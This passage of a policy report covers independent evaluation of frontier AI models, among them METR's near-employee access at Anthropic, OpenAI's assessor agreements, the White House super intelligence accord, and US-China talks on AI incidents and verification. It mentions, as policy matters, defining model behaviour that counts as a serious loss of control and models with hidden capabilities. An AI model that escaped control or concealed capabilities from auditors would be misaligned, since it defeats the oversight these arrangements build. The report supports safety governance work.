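AI companies have begun to face the same trade-off with evaluators they chose themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access close to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware and office space. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

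According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A treaty inspector would ask for similar access on behalf of a rival government. METR has some experience with a possible solution. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one after the developers had approved what it could disclose. An international inspectorate could work the same way, but a state with the power to approve disclosures could suppress important findings.

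OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

The broader American commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of controls and audits. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US government notes that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls, and that they use "will" only for regular meetings on standards. The accord is not legally binding, though Open Magazine's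 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

The commitment now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are to monitor model safety, but the announcement did not set a test, a pass mark or a consequence for failing.

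### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

Agreements between governments are less substantial. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to a continuing dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led its first round that month, and the two governments set the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026).

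The expected agenda for the November US-China talks on AI shows how far the two sides are from a ban. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the talks to begin with what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Its list of topics also included which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if a side doesn't report them. The two sides cannot write down a banned threshold until they agree on what a major risk is. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents.

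Pre-release testing is the item closest to any of the four designs. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Shared practices could become an elicitation standard, though exchanging methods commits neither side to using them. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

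Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The agreement concerns how armies use AI rather than what a model can do, and would be very hard for an outsider to check. Trump also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

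Researchers from both countries are already studying verification, ahead of their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, examines how to turn broad goals into claims that each side can check. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that these mechanisms vary in maturity. Under the designs compared here, the checkable claims would be that a training run used less than a stated number of FLOP, or that a model scored below the pass mark in an agreed test. Governments could verify either claim without first agreeing on how likely the model is to have a hidden capability.
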